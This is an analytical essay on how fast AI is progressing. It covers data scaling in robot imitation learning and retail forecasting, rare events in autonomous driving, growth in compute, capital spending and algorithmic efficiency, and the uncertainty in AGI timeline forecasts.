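In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese institutes tested the effect of the amount of data separately from the effect of its variety. People used hand-held grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple jobs. The researchers trained robots on different selections of these recordings and ran more than 15,000 trials. The main experiments tested pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. Testers scored the robots in places or with objects missing from the training data, and ran differently trained robots in random order to limit their own bias.

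As the training data covered more places and objects, the gap between the robots' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. Adding demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. When each place had its own object, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 places.

Robots trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of trials in unfamiliar places. That range includes two additional jobs, folding towels and unplugging chargers, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

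For the mouse job, the score was 0.93 out of 1 after training in 32 places. Using a line through six points, the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but they hadn't tested this. These figures imply an α of roughly 0.5, so four times as many places would halve the remaining gap. Returns are much better than with an α of 0.1, but they still shrink, since the first 32 places bring the score to 0.93 and the next 1,159 would add only 0.06.

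For a robot maker, then, where the robots work matters more than how many there are. A thousand robots in different homes would collect data from far more places than a thousand in one warehouse, which would mostly add demonstrations from the same place.

Amazon's sales forecasts give a similar warning from a different kind of business. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, examined how forecast errors changed with the number of products, N, and the number of time periods for which each product had been on sale, T. Theory suggested that errors would shrink in proportion to

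1/√N + 1/√T

Each term is a power law with α = 0.5. If N and T both start at 100, the sum is 0.2, and quadrupling either one should reduce it to 0.15. In Amazon's data, longer histories improved the forecasts, but adding more products made almost no difference.

A company that sells ten times as many products has far more data, but sales of garden hoses may do little to help predict demand for novels. The study covers one retailer and the forecasting methods it used at the time, and newer models might learn more from unrelated products. Still, the retailer gained data as it grew and got little benefit from having data on more products.

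### When users' data give a lasting lead

The economists Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that the company with the most customer data usually won't keep widening its lead, although many executives and investors believe it will.

In *Is knowledge power?*, the two economists set out seven factors that decide whether such a lead lasts.

Some of these factors limit how much anyone can learn from users. The data may improve something customers hardly care about, such as a television's programme recommendations when people choose it for its picture. The gains may stop early, as they do for a smart thermostat that quickly learns its owner's preferences. Data may also go out of date. And what a product learns from one user may not help other users, much as one product's sales history did little to improve Amazon's forecasts for other products.

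Other factors reduce a company's lead without slowing the field. Rivals may copy an improvement they can see, or buy similar data elsewhere, as makers of spam filters can. A newcomer with a better algorithm may learn more from each new customer than the leader does. In these cases the lead shrinks because other companies are catching up, so AI as a whole may still be progressing quickly.

### Rare events

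Defenders of the data loop reply that the most valuable data comes from rare situations, which are easy to miss in averages. A car may handle 90% of situations well after a moderate amount of driving, but it still needs a driver until it can also handle rare ones, such as a dust storm or a sofa in the road. Hagiu and Wright make this point about Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems. Going from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes far more driving than reaching 90% did, but it may be worth far more because lives depend on it. More data can therefore bring smaller gains in accuracy but larger gains in financial value.

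Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has estimated that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with its software by the end of September 2025. Waymo was running a driverless service with far fewer miles, though it also used lidar and detailed maps and limited its service area. The number of miles a company needs evidently depends on how it builds its system and where it operates.

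A hypothetical example shows why rare events still follow the power law. Suppose we sort them into tiers, with each kind of event one-tenth as common as those in the tier before. If each tier also has eight times as many kinds of event, it causes 80% as many failures as the previous one. Ten times as much driving lets the fleet learn one more tier, which leaves 80% of the failures and gives an α of about 0.1. If each tier had only twice as many kinds of event, 20% of the failures would remain and α would be about 0.7. Returns depend on how quickly the variety of events grows as they get rarer, which nobody knows for driving in general.

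Better selection does help. Baniodeh and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which a larger share of rare situations in the data brought significant gains. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes selecting data in the car, which also reduces storage and labelling. But the car can only save events it encounters, so selection makes each saved clip more useful without making rare events happen more often.

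Simulation could shorten the wait for rare events. Waymo (2026) has a model that can take a recording of a real event, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way, and continue it with artificial camera and lidar images. One encounter can then become thousands of training examples. However, Reis and colleagues rate both simulation and generative AI below real driving for coverage of rare events. Both methods depend on real data and have trouble reproducing unusual situations realistically.

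Waymo also says that simulation can't replace driverless experience. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that safe deployment takes more than better AI. Waymo has an interest in saying so, because it has more than 15 years of experience that newer rivals lack. But if simulated events were already a full substitute for real ones, Waymo's fleet would be a much less valuable source of data.

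### New tasks and other robots

A new task can restore high returns because the robot starts again on the steep part of the curve. The towel and charger experiments are good evidence of this, since one afternoon of work took robots to success rates of around 90%. But if every task takes the same amount of work to learn, progress is only steady. It would accelerate only if learning each task reduced the work needed for the next. The researchers trained a separate model for each task and didn't test whether that happens.

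Robots would have more data to learn from if they also used recordings from other types of robot. Open X-Embodiment, the largest shared collection mentioned in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, has more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. But models trained on it still needed extra data before they could work in a new environment.

Waymo's study gives a rough idea of how much a model can learn from watching others. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of watching others taught the models about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations that included the Waymo car. Data shared between different machines could be less useful than this ratio suggests, because all the data in the study came from the sensors on Waymo's own cars.

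Suppose a robot maker has 1 million hours of its own data and gains access to 10 million hours from other companies' robots, with each of those hours worth a quarter of one of its own. It then has the equivalent of 3.5 million hours. Its error falls by about 12% if α is 0.1, and by about 47% if α is 0.5. Either reduction would be welcome, but gaining access to this data provides it only once. To cut error by the same percentage again, the company would need the equivalent of more than 12 million hours in total.

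## Whether cloud computing speeds progress up or limits it

The computing loop works only if better AI brings in enough money, or saves enough computing, for developers to train still better AI. Part of it is clearly working, because AI revenue grew faster in early 2026 and growth in data-centre spending has sped up too. The loop has kept computing growing fast, but it has not raised the growth rate. The supply of new chips has grown at a steady rate since 2024, and the companies that buy many of them now spend more than their businesses bring in.

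### Who gets the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Renting is much quicker than building, since a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI. That gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a unit of computing power.

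Pooling also reduces waste. If two laboratories each need 100,000 chips for half the year, but in different months, a cloud company can serve both with the same 100,000. But neither renting nor pooling creates chips, and the computing capacity Anthropic gained from Colossus 1 was no longer available to xAI.

Each laboratory also has to divide its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, with 40,000 serving customers and 60,000 doing research and training. A year later, it has three times as many chips, but its customers need five times as much computing. Serving them now takes 200,000 of the 300,000 chips, which leaves 100,000 for research and training, only two-thirds more than before. The laboratory could keep more chips for research by raising prices or turning customers away, but it would then earn less to spend on new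 chips.

The same competition occurs within the cloud companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's finance chief described "unprecedented internal and external demand" for AI computing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and Google's AI laboratory shares the other half with services such as recommendations.

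Rental prices suggest that chips became scarcer in 2026. Todd writes that the price of computing has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before his spring review. When prices rise, some of the extra money that AI earns goes to higher prices instead of more chips.

### Which growth rates are rising

The table combines computing figures from Epoch AI, capital spending figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and revenue figures from Todd. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and chips.

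| Quantity | Recent growth | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times a year since 2020 | Steady on average, but recent data are poor |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | Steady, after falling from about 6 times in 2023 |
| Largest known data centre | About 2.2 times a year on current plans | Probably falling |
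| Capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Rising |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 8 times a year in early 2026 | Rising until then |

Training compute has the longest record. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 across all kinds of AI models, mostly because developers spent more. But companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train recent frontier models. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so growth may have recently fallen below the average of 5. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up, which also gives no reason to think that compute is growing faster than before.

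The largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s in November 2026. Meta plans one with the power of 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies growth of about 2.2 times a year. Growth was probably faster before November 2026, since Amazon's Indiana campus, one of the biggest running at the end of 2025, had the power of only about 500,000. But one company's building schedule can change the growth rate a lot.

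Capex has accelerated even in percentage terms. In May, Epoch AI described it as growing by a relatively steady 70% a year, and by the third quarter the four companies were spending over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. It is unclear whether that will continue. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, up from $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which would be growth of only about 37%. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. The two forecasts may differ mainly in which companies they include, because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. With SpaceX included in both years, spending would grow by a little over 50%, still more slowly than in 2026.

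Anthropic's revenue shows how quickly a growth rate can peak. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that would multiply it about 80-fold in a year. By May it was approaching $45 billion, a slower pace but still faster than the tenfold growth of 2025.

Cloud revenue covers much more than AI, but it was still accelerating in the third quarter. It grew by 39% at Amazon, the fastest growth there in nearly five years, and by 48% at Microsoft, up from 43% the quarter before. Google's cloud revenue grew by 103%, up from 63% in the first quarter, although some of that came from selling its own chips.

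### More computing or better use of it

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same result. If last year's method needed 300 chips running for a month to train a model to a certain score, and this year's needs 100 chips for a month to reach that score, efficiency has tripled.

Many estimates are close to this example. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of them. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a gain in efficiency of about 2.8 times a year. Amodei guessed about 4 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimates that better algorithms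 account for about a 3-fold fall each year.

At the other end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the record for the least training compute needed to reach each level of capability falls. (MIRI is a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI.) Its figure of 60 depends heavily on which models first reached each level. Suppose the first developer to reach a level uses ten times as much compute as a good method would have needed. When a more careful developer matches the result a few months later, efficiency appears to jump tenfold, even if nobody has invented anything. Some of the models that set early records in MIRI's data, such as Grok 3, may have been trained wastefully.

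Published estimates range even more widely, from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 50. Estimates often rest on few models because developers keep their training compute secret, and most leave out much of the improvement in post-training. They also differ in what they count as a method. Better data can save as much computing as a better algorithm, and distillation can save more. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the computing, not counting the computing needed to train the teacher.

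A further problem is that some methods save more computing at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with individual improvements removed, and found that all the improvements together reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at different sizes. The Transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

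Gundlach and colleagues conclude that most of the historical gain they could explain came from two changes, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. This conclusion depends on extrapolating a long way, from experiments with up to 10^18 operations to models trained with about 10^23.

If they are right, a laboratory can appear to make steady progress in algorithms just by buying chips. Suppose a new design's advantage over the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in computing, and developers increase computing fivefold a year. The advantage then grows about 60% a year with no further inventions. A researcher who compares each year's model with the old design will report that growth as algorithmic progress, but would report none using the new design as the reference.

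This dependence would also make it harder for AI to improve software without more chips. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test and couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions.

### Two steady rates make another steady rate

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute, which multiplies the two, grows much faster than either.

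| Year | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 | 225 |
| 3 | 125 | 27 | 3,375 |

After t years, effective compute has grown by a factor of 5^t × 3^t = 15^t. It doubles about every three months, while training compute alone doubles in just over five months and efficiency in between seven and eight. The three-month doubling time stays constant, so on a logarithmic chart the combined line is steeper than the other two but equally straight.

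When chips, budgets and data each improve at a constant rate, their combined effect also grows at a constant rate. People can easily mistake this for acceleration because they see several exponential trends at once. Growth accelerates only if at least one of the rates rises. If physical compute grew fivefold every year while efficiency grew threefold in the first year, fourfold in the second and fivefold in the third, effective compute would grow 15-fold, then 20-fold, then 25-fold.

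The same arithmetic holds if efficiency grows tenfold a year, since effective compute would then grow 50-fold every year. The uncertainty about efficiency is therefore mostly about how fast AI is improving, not whether the pace is rising. Constant growth rates would fit the steady rise in Epoch AI's index since late 2024.

### AI that improves its own data centres

AI could raise one of these rates by making better use of existing chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this at Google. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. The system works only where software can check the result, which is possible here because a data centre's running cost is easy to measure.

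AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made a kernel, a small program that runs constantly during training, 23% faster. That reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains how a kernel can run 23% faster but shorten training by only 1%. The speedup cuts the kernel's own running time by about 19%, and for that to save 1% overall, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%.

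The savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small compared with the growth of computing. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals a little over two days of growth. Google would need about 110 such savings to triple efficiency, or roughly two a week for a year. Each would have to come from somewhere new, because the system can't recover the same 0.7% twice.

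AlphaEvolve's effect on engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If engineers can optimise hundreds of programs that weren't worth the effort before, the small savings could add up.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's chips. It had also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models, which suggests there is more to gain where engineers haven't already spent years on optimisation. Google DeepMind doesn't give the total savings, so we can't tell whether they are growing from year to year. These results show that the loop exists, but the published savings are too small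 to have changed the overall pace.

### Power, memory and construction

The largest data centres now need close to a gigawatt, as much as about a million American homes. OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly threefold. Another three years at that rate would take OpenAI to almost 190 gigawatts in 2030, enough for more homes than the United States has. Chips that do more work per watt help, but growth in power will have to slow well before then.

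Memory is a separate bottleneck. A chip has to read a model's weights over and over, so AI processors sit next to stacks of very fast memory. A few companies make most of this memory, and without enough of it, chip makers can't ship more AI processors. New memory factories take years to build, so supply responds slowly to higher prices.

Data centers also take time to build, so a company that starts a gigawatt site today has to guess demand two years ahead. If demand doubles every year, it will be about four times as high when the site opens, but if it triples every year, it will be about nine times as high. The company risks leaving customers waiting if it builds too little, or buildings idle if it builds too much. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the roughly $50 billion it had planned, because other companies delivered capacity late. *Why Big Tech earnings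 are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief as saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply".

Developers have also been training for longer, and this can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that the time frontier models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Training times should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used even more chips at once.

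### Who pays for the growth

Money became the most visible limit in late 2026. Murugaboopathy (2026) reports in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* that the combined capex of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle doubled to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, while their cash from operations rose 29% to $542.9 billion. Their capex exceeded their cash from operations for the first time in records going back to 2011.

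If both growth rates lasted another year, operating cash would cover only about 63% of capex. Investors and lenders would have to provide the rest, and some are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, their worst day ever, although weak advertising revenue was also to blame. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links fears about AI spending to a much wider fall in technology shares.

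A company pays for a data centre up front and earns the money back over years, so negative cash flow doesn't prove that the spending is a mistake. Google expects its servers to last six years. The rating agency S&P expects six large cloud and AI companies, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. But until then, the loop depends on both what AI has earned and what investors expect it to earn.

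OpenAI and Anthropic can keep growing for a few years even if the cloud companies slow down, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had about 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's annual spending on AI capacity, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

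Epoch AI wrote in May that growth in computing can't last without a transformed economy, but in November that current trends look set to continue through 2030. These statements are easier to reconcile if frontier developers can take over chips from other users. Their training runs could then keep growing for much of that time, even if the total supply of chips grew more slowly.

If budgets stopped growing, progress would continue but slow considerably. Chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, so a developer with a fixed budget could still increase training compute about 1.5-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, doubling every five and a half months instead of every three. The slowdown would be worse if efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. AI-designed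 chips or robot-built factories could speed up hardware improvement, but they would take years to have much effect.

### From the data centre to the device

Advances in the cloud reach some consumer hardware quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a single top gaming chip costing less than $2,500 can run models as capable as the world's best were 6 to 12 months earlier. At 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index, that lag puts home users about 7 to 14 points behind. The real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

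If the delay stays constant, AI on home computers improves at the same rate as frontier models, just later. A speed-up or slowdown in the data centre would reach home computers within about a year.

A phone or a small robot is much further behind, partly because of memory. A model's weights have to fit in the device's memory along with everything else it is running. At two bytes per weight, a machine with 128 gigabytes can hold at most 64 billion weights. Compressing each weight to half a byte raises this to 256 billion, usually with some loss of quality. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article about running AI at home, predicts that 128 gigabytes will remain the ceiling for consumer machines until at least the end of 2026. It predicts that improvement will come from better software and from linking several machines, though linking doesn't help someone who has only one phone.

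Batteries set a tighter limit. A powerful gaming chip can draw more than 500 watts, which would empty a typical phone battery of about 15 watt-hours in under two minutes. Even at 5 watts, the battery would last only three hours, and the phone would get uncomfortably warm. A car has a far larger battery, but every watt its computers use shortens its range.

A device can avoid both problems by sending the work to a data centre, if it can wait for the answer. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, and a car on a motorway moves about 30 centimetres in that time. If a busy mobile network and the model itself bring the delay to 200 milliseconds, the car moves 6 metres. Someone asking a phone for a recipe wouldn't notice that delay, but the car has to brake using the model on board, however good the one in the data centre becomes.

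## Why the arrival of general capabilities is hard to forecast

Recent forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work run from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for very different events. Even those who agree on the event and the data can differ by years, because small changes in their assumptions greatly change the predicted date.

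### What has to happen

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, runs two AGI questions. An early version of the easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests. The system must convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human and score at least 90% on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

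On 26 October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for this question was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Because the early end of that range had already passed, forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that a developer had already announced a qualifying system, although the question was still open.

Anthony (2020) set the harder question in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy with the same title and criteria. The system has to pass a two-hour test in text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to catch it out. It also has to answer expert exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The median forecast was 8 November 2030; a year earlier, it was June 2033. An AI that could do every office job but couldn't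 control a robot's hands would fail, so the forecast date depends partly on robotics.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach three milestones. It calls an AI an automated coder if the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the other two. A company with a superhuman AI researcher would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI could automate all white-collar work.

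The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, sets a similar bar for AGI with its expert panel, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050. The typical expert therefore gives AGI by 2050 about a 40% chance, which is half of 80%.

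In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about when machines could do all human work, and worded the question in two ways. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist mostly of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap shows how strongly wording affects the answer.

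| Forecast | What has to happen | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | Four fixed tests | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Long hostile conversation, exams, programming, model car | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats most professionals at all non-physical work | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
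| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines can take over every occupation | 2023 | 2116 |

Some forecasts are too vague to include in a table like this. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but the prediction couldn't be tested until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* stated it more precisely. The essay concluded that the prediction probably wouldn't come true, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one at all.

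### The move to 2027

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave separate forecasts for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

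They work together and use the same model, but their medians were more than two years apart. Less than three months later, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the November update's authors expected a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, to arrive in 2027. Lifland's median for that milestone had been about 2030, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

METR's central estimates are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. In the update, Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the group had forecast a less than 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways.

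| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

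The dates agree fairly well, but the methods use largely the same evidence, most of it from one company and some of it self-reported. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be less unusual than it looked, several of these dates will shift together.

The same problem affects the wider shift in opinion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report the most influential new evidence behind the alarm and describes the people raising the alarm as a small world. Several forecasters who change their minds in the same week after reading the same partly redacted report provide only one piece of evidence.

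When a measurement contradicts a model this badly, either could be wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.2. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so his forecast would be right if the true figure were at the low end of METR's range, but not if it were in the middle. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid progress.

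The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group had been inconsistent about this and now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies hold AI back, the dates could pass without showing that the forecast was wrong.

### From a 40-hour horizon to a date

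The forecast date depends heavily on assumptions, such as how long a time horizon general capabilities require. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon was reportedly about 40 hours in September 2026. If general capabilities require a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, the horizon must grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings. If they require 20,000 hours, or ten years' work, it takes about 9.0 doublings.

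| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (January 2030) |
| 20,000 hours | 32 months (May 2029) | 63 months (December 2031) |

METR measured both doubling times, one over a recent period and the other over a longer one. Choosing between them moves the forecast date by 20 months or more. Making the requirement ten times as long moves it by 12 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one.

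*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly by cutting the required horizon from three years to one. This new assumption removes about 1.6 doublings, or almost six months at the faster pace, without any change in the AI.

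The calculation also uses a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept year-long projects that fail half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. If that ratio held, requiring 80% success would add 3.4 doublings, or 12 months at the faster pace and 24 at the slower. On the same fitted curve, requiring 99% success would add 11 doublings to the 50% forecast, or more than three years even at the faster pace, though such a long extrapolation gives only a rough estimate.

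Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. METR rated the messiness of its original tasks from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts notes that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but it had no tasks as messy as real research.

Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI, which is a much lower starting point. Reaching 2,000 hours from there would take 12.9 doublings, or almost four years at 3.6 months per doubling and seven and a half years at seven months. OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply that the 80% horizon is doubling much more slowly, about every 18 months. At that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 2046. Two rough estimates seven months apart can't support a forecast that long, but they are the only figures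 of this kind from inside a laboratory, and they don't support a date of 2028.

A changing doubling time has an even larger effect over long periods. The next table starts at 40 hours, and the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Each later doubling takes | Time to 2,000 hours | Time to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the one before | 26 months | 49 months |
| The same time | 20 months | 32 months |
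| 10% less than the one before | 16 months | 22 months |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Any required horizon is then reached within three years, so it hardly matters whether the requirement is 2,000 or 20,000 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the one setting that controls this shrinkage in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and leaves out time horizons. Its central estimate is that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

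By August, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. It subtracts 1 from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the result doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

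This replaces an uncertain endpoint with an uncertain starting point. Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at fourfold, which gives September 2027 if the other settings stay the same. METR's second trial found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo was encouraged that extrapolations from time horizons, programmers' speed-ups and revenue all gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the settings for each, and the update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

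### How past forecasts turned out

In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecaster made the prediction. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's. The recurring gap of about 20 years suggests that forecasters learned little from the years that passed.

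Forecasts of benchmark scores get tested sooner, and many have been far too low. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, as of June 2022. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

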